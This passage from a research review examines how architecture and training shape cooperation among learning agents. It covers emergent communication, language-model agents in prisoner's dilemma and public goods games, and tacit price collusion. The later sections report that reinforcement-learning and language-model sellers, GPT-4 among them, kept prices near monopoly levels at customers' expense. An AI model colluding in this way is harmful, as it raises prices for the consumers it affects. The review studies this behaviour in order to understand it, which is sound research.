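In other cases agents fail to communicate even though they would benefit from it. A sender has no reason to send informative messages until someone listens, and a receiver has no reason to listen until the messages are informative. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by adding two biases through the loss. One encourages senders to send messages that depend on what they have observed, and the other encourages receivers to act differently in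 response to different messages. Both made communication easier to learn in a simple one-step game, and agents with these biases also performed better in a longer, more complex game.

Changing the loss probably worked here, and not for Lipinski and colleagues, because these agents already had the information they needed to communicate.

### Comparisons between architectures

Bailey and colleagues describe several other experiments on how an agent's design affects its code, including one on network size by Resnick and colleagues (2020). Resnick and colleagues expected regular codes to appear only within a certain range of sizes, because a very small network cannot learn the task and a very large one can memorize every object. They found the lower limit but not the upper one, and larger networks seemed to produce more compositional codes. A regular code may be easier to learn than a long list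 of exceptions, even for a network that could store the list.

The way a network reads a message can also affect what the symbols mean. Devaraj and colleagues (2020) had an LSTM receiver reconstruct pictures of handwritten digits from messages that it read from left to right. The receiver drew most of the meaning from the first symbols and used later ones for increasingly fine detail.

The structure of the input may matter as well. Słowik and colleagues (2020) compared senders that processed an object as a graph, a sequence or an unordered collection, and found that the graph version led to more compositional codes. A graph represents which features belong together, so the input already contained part of the structure.

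Dagan and colleagues (2020) let architecture evolve by repeatedly replacing the worst-performing agents with altered versions of the best ones. These populations communicated more successfully, and with higher topographic similarity, than populations in which they replaced agents at random. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the first group also benefited from the removal of weak agents. Selecting the best agents without altering their networks would separate the two effects.

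It is still unclear whether recurrent networks or Transformers are better suited to compositional codes. Perkins (2021) taught several kinds of network an artificial language in which groups of symbols kept their meaning wherever they appeared in a message. Recurrent networks learned it most efficiently, with GRUs ahead of LSTMs. Transformers also succeeded, while feedforward networks learned it inefficiently. Hupkes and colleagues (2020), by contrast, found that Transformers generalized better than LSTMs on compositional tasks. Neither study had agents invent a language, and the architecture that is best at learning a compositional code may not be the best at inventing one.

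The evidence for changes to training is more consistent. One effective method is to periodically replace receivers with untrained ones, so that a code survives only if newcomers can learn it. Li and Bowling (2019) found that the benefit was greatest when they replaced all receivers at once, and that new receivers learned a code faster when it was more compositional.

Bailey and colleagues call the relative benefits of different architectures, and of the Transformer in particular, "an underexplored topic". Almost all the agents in their survey that exchange multi-symbol messages use recurrent networks such as GRUs or LSTMs. Most of the senders have fewer than 5.6 million weights, the size of an image model designed to run on phones.

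## Cooperation among language-model agents

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that is rare in research on invented languages. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and, often, to reason in writing before it answers. To have a model play a game, researchers put the rules and a transcript of earlier rounds in its prompt and ask for a move. Its weights stay fixed during play, so it can adapt to a co-player only through in-context learning, which small recurrent agents are also capable of.

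Language-model agents provide a natural test of how much architecture matters. If two transformers treat their co-players differently, the difference must come largely from their training, scale, prompts or added memory, not from the architecture they share. Transformers do, however, also differ in depth, width and other details.

A tendency that all language models share need not come from their architecture. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool. Human contributions usually decline over the game, but only one of eleven language models contributed less at the end than at the start, and seven contributed more. These models have similar architectures and also learned from much of the same text, so the experiment cannot separate the effects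 of architecture and training text.

### A wide range within one architecture

Language models can differ greatly in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Part of that gap may come from the models having different partners. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other advanced models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano also played against itself and 15 other models. The table therefore shows conditional frequencies, which Affonso calculated by pooling all the cooperation games.

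| Model | Cooperates after co-player cooperates | Cooperates after co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat, and GPT-5 Nano almost always defected. Affonso compares the Gemini 3 models to the grim strategy, but these two frequencies cannot distinguish grim from tit-for-tat, because both defect right after a defection.

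Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 played a game of known length, ten rounds, against the same kinds of fixed strategy. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. A network that can identify the final round therefore does not necessarily learn to defect in it.

A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. But cooperation also changed between generations from the same developer, falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso thinks training is responsible but acknowledges that observational data cannot identify the cause. Companies often keep their network designs secret, so outsiders may not know whether a new generation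 differs in architecture as well as training.

### More visible history

A single model's behaviour can also vary widely. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of seven models fixed and varied the number of past rounds shown in the prompt, using nine history lengths from 0 to 80 rounds. Copies of one model played each other in four games, with three runs of up to 500 rounds for each combination. The prompt instructed the agents to maximize their long-run payoff and to reason briefly in writing before each move, and it gave a 99% chance of another round.

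The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which three players each kept a point or contributed it to a pool that was multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. In the trust game, one player could make an investment that would benefit both, but the other could gain by keeping the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. If their claims differed, both received the lower amount, then the lower claimant gained 2 points and the higher claimant lost 2. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.

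The table shows cooperation rates with 2 and with 80 visible rounds, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
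| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues found that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, an effect they call the "memory curse". In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92.1% to 20.6%. They describe the other ten combinations as immune, saying that cooperation stayed at 95% or above at every history length. Their figures do not quite match this description, even excluding games with no visible history. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B counts as immune in the trust game, but its cooperation rate dropped to 90.2% with ten visible rounds before recovering.

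The paper also describes Mistral-7B in the prisoner's dilemma as consistently cooperative in one passage and as cursed in others. The model's cooperation fell from 96.9% to 85.3%, so it fails the 95% test, but its decline was much smaller than GPT-OSS-20B's.

The strict definition of cooperation makes one of the largest declines look worse than it was. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate in the traveller's dilemma fell from 89% to 8%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. Its copies had probably settled on claiming 4 each, which is twice what each would get if they undercut each other down to the lowest claim of 2.

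### What the fall depends on

Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the history or its content was responsible by replacing most of the visible history in the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation. The agents still saw 80 rounds, but only the last two were real.

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
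| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |

A long history therefore does not by itself prevent cooperation. Every model also cooperated more with the invented records than with just two real rounds, so the records did more than remove evidence of past defections.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the curse comes from the content of the history, not from an architectural limit on handling long prompts. This is reasonable, but architecture could still affect how strongly that content influences an agent. Attention gives a transformer direct access to every defection in the transcript, and a network that retained less of the transcript might react less strongly.

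The researchers also told the models to give a move without explanation. With 80 visible rounds, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game from 6.9% to 100%. In 14 of the 18 cursed combinations, cooperation declined less between 2 and 80 visible rounds when the models gave no written reasoning, though the difference was sometimes slight.

A smaller decline did not always mean more cooperation. In the public goods game with 80 visible rounds, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time with written reasoning and never without it. The two GPT-OSS models often changed little, perhaps because they were trained to reason before answering and still did so despite the instruction.

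Some of the results without reasoning look odd. Gemma-3-12B contributed 79% of the time in the public goods game with three visible rounds, but never with any other number of visible rounds. Several other three-round results also resemble those with reasoning, which may indicate a mix-up in the data. A mix-up would not affect the comparisons between 2 and 80 rounds.

The third test changed the weights. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the public goods game that emphasized long-term consequences. They trained a small set of additional weights, then merged these into the original ones, so the architecture stayed the same. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation rose in every game. The smallest gain was in the prisoner's dilemma, from 85.3% to 100%, and the largest in the traveller's dilemma, from 16.6% to 95.9%.

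This is strong evidence that training can change how a fixed architecture cooperates, but weaker evidence that forward-looking reasoning caused the change. The researchers filtered training examples for forward-looking language, not for the move chosen, but 98% of the examples that passed ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Training another copy on cooperative examples without such reasoning would help separate the two explanations. The fine-tuned model also played only against copies of itself, so the results don't show whether it would retaliate against a defector.

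### Memory outside the network

The program that runs a language-model agent sets how many past rounds appear in the prompt, so this number is not part of the model's architecture. The program could also summarize the history or retrieve only selected rounds. This external memory is part of the agent's design and serves some of the same functions as the hidden state in a small recurrent agent, but a developer can change it without altering or retraining the network.

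Liu and colleagues gave copies of the same model different amounts of history within one game. In a public goods game played with GPT-OSS-20B, one agent saw 2 rounds of history and two agents saw 80. The model contributed 37.7% of the time with the short history and 5.0% with the long one. The agents had the same weights and payoffs, so the difference must come from how much history they saw.

The researchers also report that agents with long histories made the rest of the group cooperate less, though not with every model. Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 90% of the time in the group that mixed long and short histories, compared with 83% when all three agents had short histories.

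In the trust game, Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 32.3% of the time with the short history and 4.2% with the long one. But the two roles in this game have different incentives, and the published results cover only one way of assigning the histories to the roles. Swapping the histories would show how much of the gap comes from memory rather than from the difference in roles.

### Written reasoning

Removing written reasoning often helped cooperation in these repeated games, and earlier work had found a similar pattern in one-shot games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

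| Without reasoning | Cooperation | With reasoning | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated nearly always when it reasoned. In most pairs, the two models also differ in training. Li and Shirado avoid this problem in an earlier experiment in the same paper, which used only GPT-4o in a one-shot public goods game. Its cooperation fell from 96% when it answered directly to 33% when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. GPT-4o wrote these steps itself, and they may have steered it towards defection. In one example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and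 "ensure self-interest".

Li and Shirado also tested cooperation in a repeated game, where a model that reasons its way to defection in a one-shot game might still reciprocate. The models played a ten-round public goods game without being told how long it would last. Groups of four o1 agents contributed only about 20% of the time and earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually reduced its contributions.

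Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap in a 15-round public goods game. Seven agents received 20 tokens each round and could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more at higher reasoning settings, with 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

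More recent studies do not find a consistent difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All the models except GPT-4o, the oldest, consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they used reasoning. The researchers suggest that even non-reasoning models may now learn from text that reasoning models wrote. The instructions may also matter. Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximize their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal.

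The same models cooperated much more under different rules. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, they averaged 0.07 in the one-shot games, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, and 0.80 when they could agree on payments that depended on their moves. Tewolde and colleagues found that the length of the visible history made little difference in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they tried only two to four rounds, too few to reveal the decline reported in *The Memory Curse*.

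Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, studied 41 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights in six group games. Larger models came closer to the best outcome for the group. Reasoning models were not reliably worse than others. Model family also mattered after the researchers accounted for size.

Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation varied widely between studies. It contributed more than any other model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game and cooperated 100% of the time in *The Memory Curse*'s prisoner's dilemma with 80 visible rounds. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after a co-player had cooperated. Architecture cannot explain the difference because it was the same in every study, and the training presumably was too. The games, partners and prompts all differed, so a description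 of the model as cooperative or uncooperative based on one of these studies probably reflects the test as much as the model.

### Training with the architecture fixed

The clearest evidence about training comes from successive versions of the same model. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied seven model lineages. Each included a base model trained to predict text, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. The later training changes a network's weights but not its layers or size.

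Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds with either 2 or 40 rounds of history visible. Across six games, the longer history reduced cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after fine-tuning on demonstrations and 11 points after the final training stage. Five of the seven base models cooperated more with the longer history. The memory curse therefore seems to depend heavily on the training a model receives after it learns to predict text.

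In a three-player prisoner's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, base models cooperated between 52.9% and 54.3% of the time on average at all four payoff settings, while the later versions cooperated 9% to 16% of the time. This doesn't show that base models are better at sustaining reciprocity, because a model that chose almost at random would also cooperate about half the time and would hardly react to a longer history. Some of the base models may therefore have responded little to the game. In another game, however, they cooperated less when helping reduced their own payoff more, so near-random choice can't explain all their behaviour. Conditional cooperation rates would show whether they responded to their co-players' choices.

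### Comparing architectures

No published study seems to compare different language-model architectures in social dilemmas while matching their training. Such a study could usefully compare four architectures. Dense transformers use all their weights for every token, while mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. State-space models, such as Mamba, compress the text so far into a fixed-size state, much as recurrent networks do. Diffusion language models revise many tokens at once over several passes instead of writing one at a time.

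Researchers have tested many released models, but the models differ in too many ways for these tests to isolate the effect of architecture. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), nine models cooperated at markedly different rates in the same game, but they also differed in family, size and training.

*The Memory Curse* shows how such comparisons can mislead. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 9 of 12 model-game combinations for its three mixture-of-experts models (two GPT-OSS models and Llama-4-Scout), and in 9 of 16 for its four dense models. This difference may reflect training rather than architecture, because the GPT-OSS models account for seven of the nine mixture-of-experts declines and are the only models in the study trained specifically for reasoning. Llama-4-Scout cooperated less in two of the four games, about the same rate of decline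 as the dense models.

Kumar and colleagues found that the Granite 4 and Nemotron families were furthest from the best group outcome. Both families include models that combine attention with state-space layers. It would again be a mistake to conclude that architecture caused the gap, because each family also has its own training data and methods, and the analysis did not include architecture as a separate factor. Adding more released models would not separate the effects of architecture and training if companies that choose different architectures also train their models differently.

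*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compared state-space models and transformers trained with the same data and number of weights. The state-space models matched or beat the transformers on many language tasks but were worse at in-context learning and at recalling information from the prompt. To test whether architecture affects cooperation, researchers could give such models the same further training and have them play repeated games with histories of different lengths.

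Weaker recall could affect cooperation in either direction. A state-space model might lose track of old defections and be less affected by the memory curse, or it might fail to recognize a co-player that reciprocates. In theory, its memory would not need to be very reliable to make cooperation worthwhile for a co-player. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with a 99% chance of another round, a grim player's co-player does better by cooperating as long as the grim player detects at least about 1% of defections.

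## Testing whether a finding survives a change of architecture

Suppose researchers trained a transformer and a state-space model on the same data, and the transformer cooperated 80% of the time and the state-space model 70%. Whether that counts as the same result depends on what the researchers want to know.

### Three grades of robustness

The least demanding test is whether an effect keeps its direction. In Gathering, for example, agents became more aggressive when apples were scarcer. The finding would pass this test if agents with a recurrent network did the same, even if they fired half as often overall. A stricter test is whether agents reach the same level of cooperation under the same conditions. The strictest is whether they use the same strategy, responding the same way to anything a co-player might do, including actions that are rare in ordinary play.

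The invented figures below show how a finding can pass one test and fail the next.

| Agents | Cooperation in long games | Cooperation in short games | Response to one defection | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90% | 40% | Retaliate once | – |
| Network A | 60% | 20% | Retaliate until the end | Direction |
| Network B | 90% | 40% | Retaliate until the end | Direction and level |
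| Network C | 90% | 40% | Retaliate once | Direction, level and strategy |

The direction of the effect is enough for someone choosing between long and short games, but someone who plans to put agents among unfamiliar partners needs to know which strategy the agents learned, because agents with network B could end up in permanent conflict after a single mistake.

### One basic network in Melting Pot

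Most studies of social behaviour in learning agents use a single architecture, so they cannot apply any of these tests. Even large comparisons often vary something other than architecture. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced 21 games and more than 80 test scenarios that pair trained agents with unfamiliar co-players. It compares several "agent architectures", but these are mostly different learning algorithms. According to its appendix, every agent had two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers of 64 units and an LSTM of 128 units. One algorithm added a hierarchical structure to the policy, and another added a layer that rescales its estimates of future reward.

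Keeping the network nearly constant is a good way to study algorithms and incentives. The team also trained a "prosocial" version of each algorithm, which maximized the group's average reward. These agents did worse overall in the test scenarios, partly because some had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. But in Clean Up, a version of the river-cleaning game that Shang and colleagues also used, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random. It remains unknown whether prosocial transformers would be as easy to exploit.

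The researchers also trained each type of agent only once per game, so a difference between two types could come from the random seed. They took the training settings from the original publications without further tuning.

Recording what agents with different architectures do in the test scenarios, and not just what they earn, would show whether they share a strategy. In one Clean Up scenario, four pre-trained players start by eating and then alternate between cleaning and eating every 250 steps. An agent that never forgives a defection would treat this as one and stop cleaning, while a more patient agent could clean when they eat and eat when they clean. In another scenario, a player cleans only as long as at least one other agent does.

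### Attention against Mamba

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models*, Daniel, de Kock and colleagues (2024) changed the architecture more carefully than most studies do. They started from the Multi-Agent Transformer, which uses attention to combine information from a whole team, and replaced its attention layers with Mamba blocks. They ran 40 tuning trials per task for each version, then trained the tuned version from ten seeds, with similar limits on network size. The Mamba version matched or beat the attention version on 18 of 21 team tasks. It also ran faster in large teams, because its computing time grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than its square.

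"Matched" here includes tasks where the averages differed but the confidence intervals overlapped. On one simulated battle task with a maximum score of 2, the interval was 1.24 to 1.97 for attention and 1.39 to 2.00 for Mamba, so a considerable difference could have gone unnoticed. Across all the tasks, though, there is strong evidence that the two designs perform about equally well.

These results are much weaker evidence that the architectures lead to the same dispositions. The whole team shared one reward, so no agent could gain by defecting. The swapped layers also passed information between teammates within a single step, not from one step to the next. The results therefore don't show whether a Mamba agent would remember an old defection as well as a transformer would.

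Agents that behave differently can also earn equal scores. Two warehouse robots that share their deliveries evenly can earn the same team reward as a pair in which one robot does nearly all the work. The difference appears when someone replaces the busier robot. Melting Pot includes a test of this kind, in which copies of a single agent play every role. In one of its games, agents that did well with their training partners did badly with copies of themselves, because some had learned to rely on others to do particular jobs.

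In the prisoner's dilemma, unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat earn the same until a co-player defects. Over 100 rounds against a player that always defects, an unconditional cooperator loses 100 points and a tit-for-tat player loses 1.

### Confounds in practice

Training settings are the most common confound. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues compared nine algorithms on 25 team tasks in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2021). They tuned every algorithm on one task in each family, using three seeds per combination of settings, and reused the best settings for the rest of the family. They also gave algorithms that learn only from recent play ten times as many training steps as those that reuse old experience. Both choices are reasonable, but different ones could have changed the rankings. Likewise, if researchers comparing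 architectures tuned the learning rate for a GRU and reused it for a transformer, a low cooperation rate might only mean that the transformer had not learned the game.

Borrowing a baseline from an earlier paper is even riskier. In tests by Papoudakis and colleagues, the MAPPO algorithm averaged 49.4 points in a small warehouse with four robots. Daniel and colleagues report 25.5 points for MAPPO in a task of the same name, compared with 28.3 for attention and 29.3 for Mamba. They used a different implementation of the warehouse and half as many training steps, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable. Comparing Mamba's 29.3 with the older 49.4 would lead to the wrong conclusion that Mamba was far worse than MAPPO.

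Two networks with the same number of weights can still differ in other respects. In Gathering, most of the weights process the image, so the two could differ greatly in how much they can remember. Size also affects how stable training is. In their Mamba agents, Daniel and colleagues varied the width of the internal layer that controls how strongly new input changes the hidden state. With the narrowest layer, ten runs averaged 12.7 points with a standard deviation of 1.2. With the widest, they averaged 9.7 with a standard deviation of 5.2. The difference in averages could be due to chance, but the difference in spread is too large to be.

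The same experiments show how much an average of ten runs can vary by chance. The widest setting appears in two separate sets of tests, apparently with identical networks, and averaged 9.7 points in one and 11.4 in the other.

### How many seeds are enough

The number of seeds limits how small a difference between architectures an experiment can detect. Suppose the cooperation rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and researchers train each of two architectures from 10 seeds. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(0.2²/10 + 0.2²/10), or about 0.09. Chance alone often produces gaps of up to two standard errors, so the researchers could not distinguish a gap below roughly 0.18 from no gap.

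Even if the true gap were 0.18, a study would miss it about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. The last column of the table below gives the true gap that a standard significance test would detect in 80% of studies.

| Seeds per architecture | Standard error of the difference | Two standard errors | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
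| 5 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The spread can be much larger in social dilemmas. If half the runs end at 90% cooperation and half at 10%, the standard deviation is 0.4 and all the figures in the table double.

Measuring each run for longer helps little. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had language models set prices in a simulated market and compared different stretches of the same run. Differences between runs accounted for 75% to 99% of the variation in the sellers' profits. A run that had settled on high prices mostly stayed there, so another thousand rounds would have added little information. For the same reason, 900 agents that learn together count as one run.

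### Collusion between pricing agents

Researchers have probably retested pricing with a wider range of learners than any other social dilemma. Each seller gains by undercutting the others, but all earn more if all keep their prices high. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers cooperate in this way, at their customers' expense, without an agreement.

Results are easiest to compare on a scale where 0 is the competitive level, at which no seller gains by changing its price alone, and 1 is the level that a monopolist owning all the sellers would choose. Calvano and colleagues (2020) used Q-learning agents that stored their estimates in tables. According to later papers, these agents kept prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts temporarily before returning to high prices.

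Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with Q-tables and three deep-learning algorithms. Two sellers using the same algorithm competed in each market, and each saw only the two prices from the previous round. The table gives averages over 50 seeds in a market like Calvano and colleagues', where a slightly higher price loses some customers but not all. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. PPO adjusts its policy directly from recent play, while SAC also learns from stored experience and adds a reward for exploring.

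| Learner | Price | Profit | Runs classed as collusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-table | 0.49 | 0.65 | 52% |
| Deep Q-network | 0.06 | 0.07 | 62% |
| PPO, choosing among 15 prices | 0.05 | 0.07 | 60% |
| PPO, free to choose any price in the range | 0.00 | -0.01 | 24% |
| SAC, free to choose any price in the range | 0.21 | 0.29 | 80% |

The last column is misleading on its own. Deng's team counted a run as collusive if the two sellers' prices were close together and averaged more than 0.05 on the scale. The deep Q-networks colluded more often than the Q-tables by this count, although they raised prices far less. In the remaining 48% of the Q-table runs, the two sellers settled on clearly different prices, which the researchers attribute to poor exploration.

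Collusion nearly disappeared when a neural network replaced the table, but the change in architecture may not be the only cause. The Q-tables trained for 2,000,000 steps and the networks for only 200,000, and the networks were trained to give more weight to future profits. The tuning also differed, because the researchers chose the networks' settings by how quickly an agent learned the competitive price against a rival that always charged it. This could have favoured settings that lead to competition. Running the tables and the deep Q-networks with the same discounting, training length and tuning would show how much of the gap remains.

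The comparison among the deep learners is cleaner because they all used a feedforward network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Prices still ranged from 0.00 with PPO to 0.21 with SAC when both could choose any price. The learning algorithm and its settings can thus change the outcome considerably even when the body of the network stays the same.

The format of the actions also mattered, and in a second market it probably made competitive pricing look like collusion. In this market, all customers buy from the cheaper seller, and both costs and the competitive price are 0. Deng and colleagues classed 54% of runs as collusive when PPO could choose any price, and 100% when it had to choose among 15 prices between 0 and 1. The lowest positive price available was 1/14, or about 0.07. If both sellers charge it, neither can gain by cutting its price to 0 or by raising it, so this is a competitive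 outcome given the prices available. On the scale, that outcome has a price of 0.14 and a profit of 0.27, and the agents averaged 0.15 and 0.27.

A third market has a similar problem. Each seller can supply at most 0.6 units, and Deng and colleagues again take 0 as the competitive price. But if both sellers charge 0, one can raise its price to 0.2, sell 0.2 units to customers its rival cannot serve, and earn 0.04 instead of nothing. With the 15 available prices, neither seller gains by changing its price alone when both charge 2/14, which gives each 49% of the monopoly profit. The deep Q-networks averaged 48%, with almost no variation between runs. The researchers classed all these runs as collusive, but the agents may have learned to compete. The Q-tables earned 88% of the monopoly profit in both of these markets, so the limited list of prices cannot explain their results.

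*By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) also reports that deep Q-networks and PPO agents can charge more than the competitive price without being instructed to. The direction of the original finding therefore seems to hold for at least some deep learners, but the price level does not.

It is harder to tell whether the strategy survives, because a high price can arise in different ways. Sellers may keep prices high because each expects a rival to punish a cut, or because neither has explored enough to discover that a cut would be profitable. Lee summarizes a dispute in which several groups attribute apparent collusion to insufficient exploration or to the learning rule itself. Researchers can help separate these explanations by forcing one seller to cut its price after training. If its rival cuts its own price for a few rounds and then returns to the old one, the threat of punishment probably keeps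 prices high.

### Language models in the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents set prices for both sellers in a market modelled on that of Calvano and colleagues. They told each agent to maximize long-run profit and showed it the last 100 rounds and its own notes from the previous round. They ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each of two prompts. The first prompt stressed profit again, while the second encouraged riskier experiments and included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts, but they were clearly higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits with that prompt came close to the monopoly level.

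The agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did so, and this response faded over several rounds. According to Fish and colleagues, Calvano's group had found a similar fading punishment in agents that used Q-tables. Fish and colleagues also reset some games to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war. The agent then set higher prices, which suggests that concern about price wars was part of the cause of high prices.

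A Q-table and GPT-4 differ in almost everything, including architecture, training, instructions and the amount of visible history, which makes the similarity in their results more informative. If a result persists after many parts are replaced at once, none of those parts can be essential to it, but if the result disappears, it is unclear which change was responsible.

Lee tested four inexpensive language models in a market with four sellers. Each model first ran all four sellers in 20 markets of 200 rounds. The table shows average prices and profits over the last 50 rounds, on the same scale as before.

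| Model | Price | Profit | Markets with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.33 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.78 | -0.15 | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5 Nano's prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, so its negative profit is not a sign of competition. A researcher who recorded only profits would have thought this market was the most competitive, when it actually had the highest prices.

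Claude and Gemini earned statistically indistinguishable profits but behaved differently. Claude's markets settled on prices between 1.75 and 2.25, close to the monopoly price of 2.05. Sixteen of Gemini's markets also earned close to the monopoly profit, but the other four stayed at Gemini's opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. Neither model reliably punished price cuts once a market had settled. Across all of Lee's markets, when a rival undercut a seller, Gemini lowered its price in the next round 22% of the time and Claude 18% of the time. High prices among these models therefore seem to depend less on punishment than Fish and colleagues found with GPT-4.

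Lee also mixed the models, and the results were often far from the average of the single-model markets. DeepSeek sellers earned a profit of 0.24 when they competed only with each other but 0.87 when they shared a market with two Gemini sellers. The Gemini sellers kept their prices slightly higher and earned only 0.59. When each model ran one seller, the average profit was 0.02. The evidence for most individual combinations is weak after allowing for the number of comparisons. GPT-5 Nano's effect on stability is much clearer, since only 11 of the 100 markets that included it settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

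None of this evidence isolates the effect of architecture. The four language models differ in training and probably in size, while Deng and colleagues used the same hidden layers for all their deep learners. Researchers have retested pricing collusion with many algorithms and models, but apparently no one has changed only the neural network architecture.

### A better experiment

A follow-up to the experiment by Weis and colleagues could test every combination of two architectures (a GRU and a transformer), two payoff tables, and the two partner pools from the original experiment (learners only, or half learners and half fixed strategies). With 20 seeds for each of the eight combinations, this would take 160 training runs.

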